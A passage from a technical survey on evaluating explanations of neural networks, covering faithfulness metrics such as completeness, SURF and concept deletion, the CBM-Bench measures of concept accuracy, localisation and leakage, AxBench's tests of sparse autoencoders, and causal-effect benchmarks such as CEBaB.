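Deletion, ROAR and weight randomisation all concern faithfulness, but other automatic tests measure different properties. In their review, Dembinsky and colleagues sorted more than 400 metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and assigned each group to one or more of seven properties. They call faithfulness "fidelity".

| Property | What a good explanation does | Metric groups | Example of a measure |
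|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | reflects the model's actual reasoning | 18 | fall in output after deletion |
| Plausibility | matches human expectations | 12 | agreement with other explanation methods |
| Continuity | stays similar for similar inputs | 6 | change in the map after slight noise |
| Parsimony | stays short | 5 | number of features listed |
| Coverage | exists for every case | 2 | share of inputs with an explanation |
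| Consistency | stays the same when repeated | 2 | variation between runs |
| Efficiency | takes little computation | 1 | running time |

A property with more groups of measures has attracted more alternative proposals, but it is not necessarily measured better. Running time can be measured with a timer, whereas researchers have not agreed on how to measure fidelity despite proposing 18 groups of measures for it. Dembinsky and colleagues found 75 publications on tests that, like deletion, change the inputs an explanation ranks highest, 10 on tests that retrain the model, and only 5 on tests that randomise its weights. The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with annotated or generated reference answers, which the tests in this section do not need.

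Few of the metrics have a threshold that separates good explanations from bad ones, so most papers can only rank methods against each other. These rankings can change with the evaluation strategy. Rong and colleagues report that different strategies based on changing pixels rank attribution methods in conflicting orders. A researcher who tries several measures and publishes only the most favourable could make many methods look best.

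Optimising a metric directly creates a similar risk. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) trains networks so that their explanations score well on insertion and deletion. Citing Goodhart's law, Dembinsky and colleagues warn that a metric may stop being a reliable test once it becomes a target. An evaluator would need to assess such a network's explanations with a measure not used in its training.

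### Completeness and concept deletion

Of the 41 groups, Dembinsky and colleagues found published uses with concept-based explanations for only 6, compared with 25 for attribution maps. They thought another 16 could be adapted to concepts.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for a whole set of concepts, to detect the omissions that TCAV scores can't reveal. They split the network into an early part, which produces activations, and a late part h, which turns activations into class probabilities. Each concept is a direction in the activations, and v(x) lists how closely input x matches each direction. A mapping g converts that list back into activations, and h then predicts the label from them. The completeness score is

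$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g \Pr\left[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}\big(g(v(x))\big)\right] - r}{\Pr\left[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\right] - r}$$

Here y is the true label, f is the full network and r is the accuracy of random guessing. "Sup" means that the evaluator uses the best mapping g available, in practice a small trained network with 500 hidden units. The score is 0 when predictions from the concepts are no more accurate than chance, and 1 when they are as accurate as the full network. For a film-review classifier with 90% accuracy, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97. If chance is 50%, predictions from those concepts were about 89% accurate, since (0.888 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.97.

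Completeness can change abruptly when the evaluator adds one concept. Suppose a model answers "yes" when exactly one of two independent concepts is present, and each concept is present in half of the inputs. Knowing whether one of them is present leaves the answer at 50:50, so each concept alone has a completeness of 0, while the pair has a completeness of 1. To divide the credit, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, which averages the gain from adding a concept over the possible orders of adding the concepts. Here each concept receives 0.5.

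Ranking concepts by this measure of importance can give a different order from ranking them by their effect on the output. In the film-review model, one concept covered direct condemnation ("worst", "awful") and another covered milder negative wording. The milder one had the higher Shapley value, 0.306 against 0.280. But when the researchers appended phrases typical of each concept to test reviews, direct condemnation lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, while the milder phrases lowered it only to 0.364. They suspect that the milder concept contributes more to completeness because it detects weakly negative reviews that the other misses, so both rankings could be right.

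The formula is also limited because it counts correct labels rather than agreement with the model. If the full network and the prediction from concepts were each right on 90% of images but made mistakes on different ones, completeness would equal 1 even though the concepts failed to reproduce the network's errors. Another concern is that the trained mapping g may perform computations that the explanation doesn't describe.

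Concept deletion avoids a trained mapping. Some methods grey out the pixels where a concept appears, and others remove the concept from the activations. For a concept direction v, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, compute the smallest change that removes it from activations a:

$$a' = a - \frac{v \cdot a}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

After deleting a concept from the model's activation, the evaluator records how much the output changes. For the activation a = (3, 4) and the concept direction v = (1, 0), the deletion leaves (0, 4), which no longer contains the concept. The deletion may also change the values of other concepts. The value of a concept with the direction (0.6, 0.8) falls from 5.0 to 3.2, so the evaluator can't attribute the whole change in output to the deleted concept.

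### Surrogates and SURF

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that both approaches have overstated how faithful concept-based explanations are. Their paper, which appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, covers methods that discover concepts without labels. They found that each new method came with its own new measure of faithfulness, and that nobody had compared the measures.

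They object to concept deletion for the same reasons that critics had objected to deleting pixels. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly, and the altered activations may be unlike anything the network normally produces. They left deletion tests out of their experiments for these reasons, so the paper argues that the tests are unreliable without measuring how much they inflate a score.

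Some evaluations test a surrogate, which takes an explanation and computes the model's output from it. If the explanation is faithful, the surrogate's output should match the model's. The completeness score uses a surrogate with g as its trained part. ICE, another method of finding concepts, uses one that reconstructs the activations from the concept values and feeds them to the network's final layer. Kumar and Ahuja object that a user sees only a few concepts with importance weights and would have to connect these to the prediction mentally. If the match depends on a network the user doesn't see, with a million trained parameters, it doesn't show that the user can make that connection. Neither surrogate uses the importance weights, so wrong weights can't lower the score. Both evaluations also cover only the predicted or correct class, so they miss errors on the others.

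Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF ("surrogate faithfulness"), replaces the trained part with a weighted sum. The estimated score for class i is

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}$$

where p_{i,k} is the value of concept k in the input and α_{i,k} is its stated importance for the class. If "stripes" has a value of 2 and an importance of 3 for "zebra", and "grass" has a value of 1 and an importance of 0.5, the estimate is 6.5. A model score of 8 would leave an error of 1.5. The choice of a sum follows from the network itself, whose final layer also multiplies activations by weights and adds the results.

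SURF reports two errors, each averaged over the test images. The first is the mean absolute difference between the real and estimated scores of all classes. The second is half the sum of the absolute differences after converting the scores to probabilities. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the share of probability that would have to move between classes to make the two outputs equal.

The random-concept check starts from an explanation known to be correct. The final layer's weights, rewritten as one concept direction and one importance per class, reproduce the layer's output exactly. Kumar and Ahuja used these directions and importances as a perfect explanation of a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 categories. They then randomised the importances, and finally the concept directions as well. Under a sound measure, the error should be zero for the perfect explanation and rise as the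 randomness increases. The table shows the probability error under each measure.

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's surrogate | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| Trained surrogate from the completeness score | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's surrogate did not detect the random importances, as expected, because its formula omits importances. The trained surrogate reversed the correct order. With random concepts it picked the same top class as the network on 97.6% of images, compared with 9.0% with the perfect explanation. A trained surrogate can evidently match the network well because of its training rather than the concepts. But the check doesn't fully replicate the completeness score, because Kumar and Ahuja gave the surrogate one concept value for each class, while Yeh and colleagues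 used all the concepts together.

SURF's error was also bound to be zero, because with the layer's own weights its formula is the same as the layer's, apart from a constant. The check shows that SURF avoids a serious fault that the other measures have, but not that it ranks two imperfect explanations correctly.

Kumar and Ahuja then benchmarked seven published methods on the same classifier, allowing each about five concepts per class. CDISCO, ICE and CRAFT find concepts by factorising activations into simpler parts. Yeh and colleagues built ConceptSHAP around completeness. MCD describes each concept with several directions instead of one, and HU-MCD adds image segmentation to make the concepts easier to recognise. The seventh method is a sparse autoencoder.

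| Method | Probability error (SURF) | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the model. Even for the best one, almost a fifth of the predicted probability would have to move to match the network's output. ICE nearly always identified the top class but matched the rest of the distribution badly, so its score depends heavily on the choice of metric. On a second task, predicting yes-or-no attributes of faces, CDISCO and ConceptSHAP were right about half the time and CRAFT only 19.6% of the time. On a third, estimating age, the sparse autoencoder was off by 3.67 years on average and CDISCO by 32.6.

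They suggest that most of the methods fail partly because they learn each class's concepts only from images of that class. Concepts that describe zebras well may give meaningless values on a photograph of a piano, but SURF requires a sensible "zebra" score there too. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as the number of concepts grew, and both soon levelled off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both used few concepts, although its developers had claimed greater faithfulness based on a deletion test.

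The low scores need careful interpretation because SURF uses importances as multipliers, while ICE's importances are TCAV scores, which are shares of inputs and were never meant to be weights. An explanation could therefore rank its concepts correctly and still have a large error because its numbers are on the wrong scale. MCD and HU-MCD had an advantage because Kumar and Ahuja computed these methods' importances from the network's final-layer weights. The benchmark is strong evidence that users can't recover the model's output by adding up the concepts these methods show them, but weaker evidence that the concepts themselves are wrong. SURF is also limited to the final layer, because the path from earlier layers to the output isn't linear.

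### Testing the measures themselves

Li and colleagues judged measures by their reliability and validity, criteria taken from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. A measure is reliable if repeated measurements agree, and valid if it captures the property it is supposed to capture. They tested seven measures of faithfulness, which either remove a concept from a language model or strengthen it very slightly, and which record the effect on the output in different ways. They also tested automatic measures of readability, most of which score the similarity in meaning between the words that activate a concept. They ran the tests on 200 concepts from Pythia-70M, a small language model. Half were single neurons and half were features of a sparse autoencoder.

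For reliability, they ran each measure twice and also compared its results across ten batches of text, with 0.9 as the minimum for both. Four measures failed:

- A score in which a language model describes a concept and then predicts its activations from the description gave different results when repeated.
- The measure that strengthened a concept slightly and recorded the change in training loss varied too much between batches.
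- Two readability measures that count how often words occur together also varied too much between batches.

To assess validity, Li and colleagues checked whether measures of the same property ranked concepts similarly and measures of different properties did not. They compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. The six remaining faithfulness measures had an average correlation of around 0.5 with each other and correlations of 0 to 0.3 with readability measures. They consider this acceptable evidence of validity.

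The individual correlations are less reassuring. Among the measures meant to test faithfulness, the one that removed a concept and recorded the effect on the whole output distribution had a correlation of only 0.17 with those that strengthened the concept slightly, but 0.30 with one of the readability measures. The highest correlations, around 0.9, were between measures that changed the concept in the same way and differed only in whether they recorded the correct word or the predicted one. Such pairs would agree even if that way of changing the concept were unsound.

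Reliability and agreement are useful for rejecting measures, but they cannot replace tests on cases with a known answer. ICE's surrogate would pass any test of repeatability. Li and colleagues worked mainly with the third layer of a model with 70 million parameters. They found similar patterns in other layers and in GPT-2, but both models are tiny by current standards, and it is unclear whether the same measures would pass on a large model.

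## Concept explanations scored against labelled data

Human labels provide some of the correct answers that the tests above lack. If annotators have recorded which photographs show a striped wing, an evaluator can count how often a model predicts "striped wing" correctly. If they have also outlined the wing, the evaluator can check whether the evidence for the prediction comes from that area. The evaluator can also estimate leakage by comparing the predicted concept values with the true ones.

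### The data sets and their faults

The most common data set in this work is CUB-200, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 312 attributes such as bill shape. *Measuring What Matters* surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020, and 72 of them used CUB-200. The next most common were AwA2 (animals, 22 papers), CelebA (faces, 21) and SkinCon (skin lesions, 15).

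Researchers collected most of these datasets for other purposes. Each of the ten most used has at least one of four faults, and CUB has all four. Six contain noisy labels, where annotators made mistakes or were unsure. Five have missing values, such as "not visible" in CUB or "not mentioned" in the chest X-ray set CheXpert. Eight include subjective concepts, on which careful annotators could disagree. In five, correcting a concept has no clear practical purpose. For example, little depends on predicting more accurately whether a face is attractive.

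Koh and colleagues reduced CUB's attributes to the 112 that are usually present in at least ten species, and many later papers use the same 112. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) point out in *CBM-Bench* that CUB also gives each species a single list of concept values, which applies even to photographs in which a branch hides a listed feature. A model can therefore get "striped belly" right by identifying the species first and inferring the belly pattern from it, whereas a CBM is supposed to predict the concepts first and use them to identify the species.

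### Concept accuracy and localisation

CBM-Bench evaluates CBMs on more than accuracy. Alshami and colleagues applied it to six models that learn from concept labels, all built on a ResNet-50, and trained each model three times. Three are "hard" models, which pass only yes-or-no concept values to the label predictor, and the other three are "soft" models, which pass continuous values. The researchers used CUB and two data sets with outlines of object parts. PartImageNet has 40 part concepts for 158 classes, and their version of Pascal-Part, limited to images with one annotated object, has 89 concepts for 20 classes.

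Five of the six models predicted at least 95% of concept values correctly on every data set. The sixth, a soft model called MCBM, reached 72% on CUB and 77% on Pascal-Part. These figures overstate how well the models recognise concepts, because most concepts are absent from most images. The part counts for PartImageNet imply that an average training image shows about 3 of the 40 parts, so a model that always predicted "absent" would be right about 92% of the time.

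To measure localisation, Alshami and colleagues used the Energy Pointing Game (EPG). It takes an attribution map for one concept and computes the share of positive attribution that falls inside the outline people drew:

$$\mathrm{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{p \in R} \max(a_p, 0)}{\sum_{p} \max(a_p, 0)}$$

Here a_p is the map's attribution for pixel p, and R is the set of pixels inside the outline. The sum in the denominator covers the whole image, and negative attributions count as zero. If the map for "car side mirror" contains 50 units of positive attribution, 10 of them on the mirror, the score is 0.2.

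Alshami and colleagues summarise the scores as around 40% on CUB for the hard models, 16% on PartImageNet and 5% on Pascal-Part. The models predicted concepts accurately but localised them poorly. The researchers obtained these scores with Grad-CAM and repeated the test with two other attribution methods. The table shows the range of the six models' averages. For comparison, its first column of numbers gives the approximate score of a map that spreads attribution evenly over the image, calculated from the average size of the outlines.

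| Data set | Evenly spread map | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 12% | 26–40% | 53–68% | 22–29% |
| PartImageNet | 7% | 11–17% | 20–23% | 11–12% |
| Pascal-Part | 5% | 6–7% | 8–10% | 5–6% |

The scores on Pascal-Part are hardly better than those of a map with no information about the concept. The scores on CUB are higher, probably because the target is easier. Alshami and colleagues report sizes for CUB outlines that cover the whole bird, so a map for "striped wing" could apparently score well by highlighting the head.

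The attribution method changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. On CUB, MCBM came last with Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM but tied for first with Input × Gradient. Across pairs of methods, the rank correlation between the six models' scores averaged 0.62 on PartImageNet, 0.16 on CUB and 0.10 on Pascal-Part. EPG therefore tests the model and the attribution method together, and a low score doesn't show which of them caused it.

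Grad-CAM's maps are also coarse. On a ResNet-50 it normally uses a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each covering about 2% of the image, while a car's side mirror in PartImageNet covers 0.47% on average. Even a detector that responded only to the mirror could therefore score below 25%. But Guided Grad-CAM produces finer maps, and its scores on the two part data sets were also low. The evidence for weak localisation is fairly good, but the exact percentages are hard to interpret unless the attribution method is named.

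### What PartImageNet reveals about leakage

CBM-Bench measures task leakage, the extra label information in a predicted concept value, as a share of the label's uncertainty. The concept-to-label leakage (CTL) of concept i is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y)}{H(y)} - \frac{I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here ĉ_i is the concept's predicted value, c_i is its true value and y is the label. H(y) is the entropy of the label, meaning its uncertainty before anything is known about the image. If the true value of "tail" removes 3% of that uncertainty and the predicted value removes 8%, CTL is 0.05. The model's score is the average over all concepts. Hard CBMs had almost no leakage by this measure, while soft CBMs had more, especially on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part.

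The accuracies on PartImageNet show the effect more directly. Its concepts are coarse, such as "quadruped head", "quadruped body", "quadruped foot" and "quadruped tail". Two species of quadruped photographed with all four parts in view have identical concept values, so the values alone can't distinguish them. Alshami and colleagues measured how much this matters by training a label predictor on the true yes-or-no values.

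| What the label predictor receives | Task accuracy |
|---|---|
| True yes-or-no concept values | about 12% |
| Predicted values from hard CBMs | 9–10% |
| Predicted values from soft CBMs | 71–75% |
| Image features, with no concepts (ordinary ResNet-50) | 77% |

The true values support an accuracy of about 12%, but soft CBMs reached 71% or more with predicted values for the same 40 concepts. The label predictor in a CBM has no other access to the image, so the predicted values must contain much information about the class that the true values lack. This is leakage as defined earlier.

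One of the soft models, the concept embedding model (CEM), represents each concept with 16 numbers, so its bottleneck can hold a lot of extra information. But the standard CBM reached 71%, with the highest concept accuracy of all, at 99%. Values of 0.97 and 0.99 for "quadruped head" both count as correct, but the label predictor can use the difference between them, as it did in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits. Someone reading this CBM's explanation would see that the animal has a head, a body, feet and a tail, but learn almost nothing about why the model chose one species over another.

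Alshami and colleagues suggest that near-perfect concept accuracy probably limits leakage in soft models. CTL on PartImageNet fell as they gave concept errors more weight in training, which gives this some support. But the jump from 12% to 71% shows that a lot of leakage can still remain, and CTL may understate it because it measures each concept separately. If each of the 40 predicted values carried a different fortieth of the information about the label, together they would identify the class exactly, but no single concept could have a CTL above 1/40, or 0.025. Comparing task accuracy with that of a predictor trained on the true values avoids this problem.

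### Purity and output completeness

Purity measures whether each true concept corresponds to one predicted concept. Alshami and colleagues compute an agreement score for every pair of true and predicted concepts, which is 1 when each value determines the other and falls toward 0 as the two become less related. For each true concept, they subtract the second-highest score from the highest, then average the differences. Hard CBMs scored higher than soft ones on all three data sets.

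A perfect model can have low purity if its concepts usually occur together. When a quadruped's head is visible, its body usually is too, so the predicted value for "body" also agrees well with the true value for "head". Purity scores are therefore hard to compare across data sets. The formula also takes the best match regardless of concept names, so a model that swapped the names "head" and "tail" would get the same score, although concept accuracy would reveal the mistake.

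Output completeness applies deletion and insertion to concepts instead of pixels. The evaluator masks one concept at a time, records the average change in the score for the correct class, and ranks the concepts by that change. Setting the concepts to zero in this order produces a deletion curve for task accuracy, and restoring them produces an insertion curve. On CUB, the area under the deletion curve was 0.465 for CEM and between 0.071 and 0.114 for the other models, so CEM spreads its evidence over many more concepts. Output completeness measures how much task accuracy depends on a few concepts, whereas Yeh and colleagues' completeness score measures whether a set of concepts is sufficient.

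The areas can be misleading when models differ in accuracy. On PartImageNet, the hard CBMs had the best deletion areas, about 0.01, but their accuracy was only about 10% before any concepts were deleted. On CUB, the comparison is fair because all six models started at 70–74% accuracy.

Alshami and colleagues also combine three of the measures into an "intervention risk", the sum of CTL, 1 − EPG and 1 − purity. They describe it as a heuristic. It estimates how far users can rely on concept corrections, and computing it doesn't require correcting any concepts. Its value changes with the attribution method used for EPG.

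When a model discovers its own concepts, evaluators have no labels to compare them with, and measures of the same property can conflict. CBM-Bench includes two scores for whether a discovered concept mixes several meanings. For the first, a vision-language model describes the image regions that activate the concept, and the score rises with the variety of the descriptions. The second is based on whether numerical representations of those regions fall into separate clusters. CFM and MSAE, two models based on sparse autoencoders, ranked among the worst of five models on the first score but at the top on the second.

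### Important concepts that are not in the image

CBM-Bench mainly evaluates the concept values, while *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) evaluates the concepts that an explanation ranks as most important. The paper studies post-hoc CBMs, which add a bottleneck to a trained network. For each concept, the analyst trains a CAV on example images and uses it to compute a concept value for every new image. A single layer of weights then turns the concept values into class scores, and a concept's importance for a prediction is its value multiplied by its weight.

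The concept ranked most important was present in 49% of CUB's test images, and in 55% of those where the model identified the species correctly. Of the top five concepts, 41% were present. For one American redstart, a bird with a black throat, the concept ranked most important was "white throat".

When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by value alone, the top concept was present 84% of the time, so most of the mismatch arises when the model combines values with weights. Some of the mismatch may reflect sensible reasons for a prediction. A concept with a negative value and a negative weight contributes positively, so "white throat" could rank first for a redstart prediction because the throat is not white and redstarts don't have white throats. But a reader who sees only the words "white throat" would still be misled.

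Aysel and colleagues also checked whether the model located each concept in the right part of the image. CUB marks the centre of 12 body parts, and they matched 89 of the 112 concepts to one of these. For the top concept, the most strongly activated twelfth of the image contained the right point 13% of the time, and the most strongly activated half contained it 59% of the time. Random regions of those sizes would contain it about 8% and 50% of the time, so the maps were only slightly better than chance. They call their measures sanity checks and don't claim that they show whether an explanation is useful. They tested one kind of model on one data set, and a CBM trained on labels for individual images should do better, as they acknowledge.

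### How the labelled data shape the explanation

Many methods explain an existing classifier using a separate set of labelled images, called a probe data set. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested whether the choice of this set matters. They used each of two probe data sets, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same classifier of scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields.

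Their simplest method fits a weighted sum of the labelled concepts to the classifier's predictions. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. A second method names individual neurons after the concept that activates them most. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different names from the two datasets, including one that was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

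CAVs also changed with the probe data set. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one from each data set. The average cosine similarity between the two was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Yet most of the vectors were good at separating images with their concept from images without it. The classifier was the same throughout, so the model can't have caused these changes. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in image content are responsible, since dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. They recommend a probe data set similar to the model's training data, but few data sets have concept labels.

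Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. They trained simple linear classifiers to detect each concept from a network's features and scored them with average precision, adjusted so that common and rare concepts are comparable. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a collection that includes both ADE20k and Pascal, and 37.5% for the scene classes. On CUB it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. One method explained "bathroom" (which scored 43.3%) with toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). They argue that if a network detects bathtubs so poorly, it is doubtful that it uses them to recognise bathrooms.

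The 2.3% on CUB is not directly comparable with the concept accuracies of 95% and more in CBM-Bench, because the two studies measured different things. Alshami and colleagues trained whole networks to predict the concepts, and counted each correct prediction that a concept was absent towards accuracy. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on features learned for another task, and adjusted the score as if each concept appeared in 1 image out of 200, so false alarms lower it sharply.

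Ramaswamy and colleagues hold that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are learnable. That seems too strict, because several unreliable cues can add up to a reliable decision. A network that often misses bathtubs and showers may still recognise most bathrooms from whichever cue it detects. Their result is a good reason to doubt explanations that rely on one or two hard-to-learn concepts, but not enough to reject them without further tests.

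### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Human concept labels for text are rare, so *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses generated labelled examples. Its 500 concepts come from the automatically generated names of sparse autoencoder features in two sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open language models. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts containing each concept. Some of the negative examples, which lack the concept, were deliberately difficult, such as texts that use a related word in a different sense.

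The benchmark has two tasks. In detection, a method scores each text for the presence of the concept. The measure is AUC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. Steering tests whether a method can make the model write about the concept while still following an unrelated instruction. Another language model rates the result from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
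|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its automatic name | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Difference in means, a very simple method, averages the model's activations over texts with the concept, subtracts the average over texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. It clearly outperformed the sparse autoencoders on both tasks.

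Most of the gap in detection seems to come from how the features were named. The simple methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept, while the autoencoder used only the feature named after the concept. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose the best feature, the autoencoder's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The autoencoders had often learned a suitable feature, but the automatic naming had given the concept's name to a different one.

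A high detection score is weak evidence about what Gemma represents. The bag-of-words method, which counts the words in a text and never uses Gemma's activations, scored 0.914, so vocabulary alone was enough to recognise most of the concepts in the generated texts.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut AxBench's conclusion about steering. They named features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, steering with these features did about as well as AxBench's result for LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small number of extra weights, but prompting still did better.

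The two studies are not fully comparable, because Wu and colleagues fixed the list of concepts in advance, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen tested the concepts that their features matched best. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. The two studies agree, however, that automatic names had made sparse autoencoders look worse than they are.

*SAEBench* (2025) covers more uses of sparse autoencoders. Its eight groups of measures include sparse probing, which tests whether a few features can predict a labelled property, and feature absorption, in which a general feature can fail to activate on some cases it should cover. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines such benchmarks themselves.

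### Correlated concepts

Labels record what is in the data, but a model may use something else that occurs alongside it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs show both a bathtub and white tiles, and the rest show neither. A model that detects only the tiles will have a concept accuracy of 100% for "bathtub", and no count of right and wrong answers on these photographs can reveal the mistake. Outlines of the bathtubs help if the attribution map highlights the wall instead of the tub, but the conclusion then depends on the map being accurate. More photographs help only if some of them show a bathtub without white tiles, or white tiles without a bathtub.

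A concept that the model represents may also have little effect on its output. In AxBench, the linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction barely steered the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the methods they tested sometimes find correlations instead of causes. They suggest generating images with and without a concept and observing how the predictions change. SUB, a benchmark for CBMs, similarly replaces one attribute of a bird at a time.

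## Concept explanations tested by changing one concept at a time

Editing an input can separate a concept from the things that usually occur with it. To test whether a model detects bathtubs or the white tiles beside them, an evaluator can edit out the bathtub and leave the tiles. The model should then stop predicting "bathtub" if it responds to bathtubs, but not if it responds to the tiles. An input edit is therefore stronger evidence than a label, if it changes only the concept.

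Edits can also provide a correct answer to check explanations against. If an evaluator edits a concept and measures how much the output changes, an explanation's estimate of that concept's influence should match the measurement. The text benchmarks below use edits this way. The image studies use them to check whether a CBM's predicted concepts change to match the edited picture.

### The causal effect of a concept

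Suppose a model reads restaurant reviews and gives probabilities for "negative", "neutral" and "positive". For the review "The soup was wonderful, but the waiter ignored us", it outputs (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). An editor changes the service from bad to good: "The soup was wonderful, and the waiter looked after us." The output is now (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) of the change is the difference between the two outputs, here (−0.1, −0.2, +0.3). In general, for a model N and a concept C that changes from c to c′,

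$$\mathrm{ICaCE}(x,\, c \to c') = N(x_{C=c'}) - N(x_{C=c})$$

The causal concept effect (CaCE) is the average of this difference over many inputs. If better service raises the probability of "positive" by 0.3 in one review and by 0.1 in another, the average effect is 0.2. An explanation that gives 0.2 for both reviews matches the average but is off by 0.1 for each review.

The error of an explanation method E is its average distance from the measured effects over a set D of edited pairs:

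$$\mathrm{Error}(E) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,x') \in D} \mathrm{Dist}\big(N(x') - N(x),\; E(x,\, c \to c')\big)$$

The result depends on the choice of distance. Cosine distance compares only the direction of the two effects, the norm difference compares only their size, and Euclidean distance is sensitive to both. The table shows all three distances for two wrong explanations of the waiter review.

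| Estimated effect | Cosine distance | Norm difference | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true effect: (−0.05, −0.10, +0.15) | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| The true effect reversed: (+0.1, +0.2, −0.3) | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |

Cosine distance gives a perfect score to the explanation that halves the effect, and the norm difference gives a perfect score to the explanation that reverses the effect.

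### Restaurant reviews edited by people

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) is a large set of edited texts for measuring these effects. It is based on 2,299 reviews from OpenTable, a restaurant-booking site. Crowdworkers rewrote the reviews to meet a goal, such as making the service positive or removing any mention of it, while keeping everything else the same. The goals covered four aspects (food, service, ambiance and noise), each of which could be positive, negative or unknown. The full set has 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers then labelled the aspects in each text, and the majority label matched the editor's goal for 99% of the edits.

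Crowdworkers also gave each text a star rating. Changing the description of the service from negative to positive raised their ratings by 0.98 stars on average. The same change raised the ratings predicted by BERT, a language model fine-tuned on the reviews, by 1.42 stars. A faithful explanation of this model would have to report the 1.42-star effect, because the 0.98 figure describes how people rate restaurants.

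Abraham and colleagues tested six earlier explanation methods, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, against a simple baseline. For the waiter review, the baseline would find another customer's review with the same aspect labels as the edited text (good food, good service, nothing about ambiance or noise). It would then subtract the model's output for the original review from the model's output for the other review. The two reviews might describe different restaurants in different words.

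Even so, the baseline performed best overall. Only two methods, INLP and S-Learner, equalled the best score on any of the three distances. INLP removes a concept from the model's internal representation, and S-Learner predicts the model's output from the four aspect labels.

The comparison was uneven, however, because the baseline and S-Learner used both the direction of the change and the predicted labels for all four aspects, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP used neither. The poor scores of TCAV and ConceptSHAP show that they can't estimate the effect of a specific change in a specific review. The scores are weaker evidence about how well TCAV serves its original purpose, which was to test whether a class is sensitive to a concept at all.

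Later methods did much better by learning from edited pairs. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) trained a second model to imitate the one they wanted to explain. It received an original review plus a marker for the change, such as "service becomes positive", and learned to produce the first model's output for the edited review. For BERT, this method reduced the Euclidean error from 0.74, the best earlier result, to 0.45. When they replaced the human edits in training with other customers' reviews that had the right aspect labels, the error was 0.63. Part of the gain may come from learning how CEBaB's crowdworkers edit, since the test pairs were also human edits.

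### Reviews of a world that never happened

When a diner complains about a rude waiter, nobody can observe what the same diner would have written if the waiter had been polite. A crowdworker who wasn't at the restaurant can only approximate that review by rewriting the real one. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) therefore regard human edits as an imperfect reference for causal effects. They also object to the amount of human work involved. For CEBaB, people had to write almost 12,800 edits, label each aspect of every text five times, and give each text a star rating five times.

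Their alternative is to generate both texts of a pair from a structural causal model. This consists of a graph showing which concepts influence which, and an equation that computes each concept from its causes and a random number. One of their three data sets contains interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts whether a nurse will experience violence at work. In this data set, the equation for the nurse's department is

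$$D = \mathrm{round}(0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + 0.4 + \varepsilon)$$

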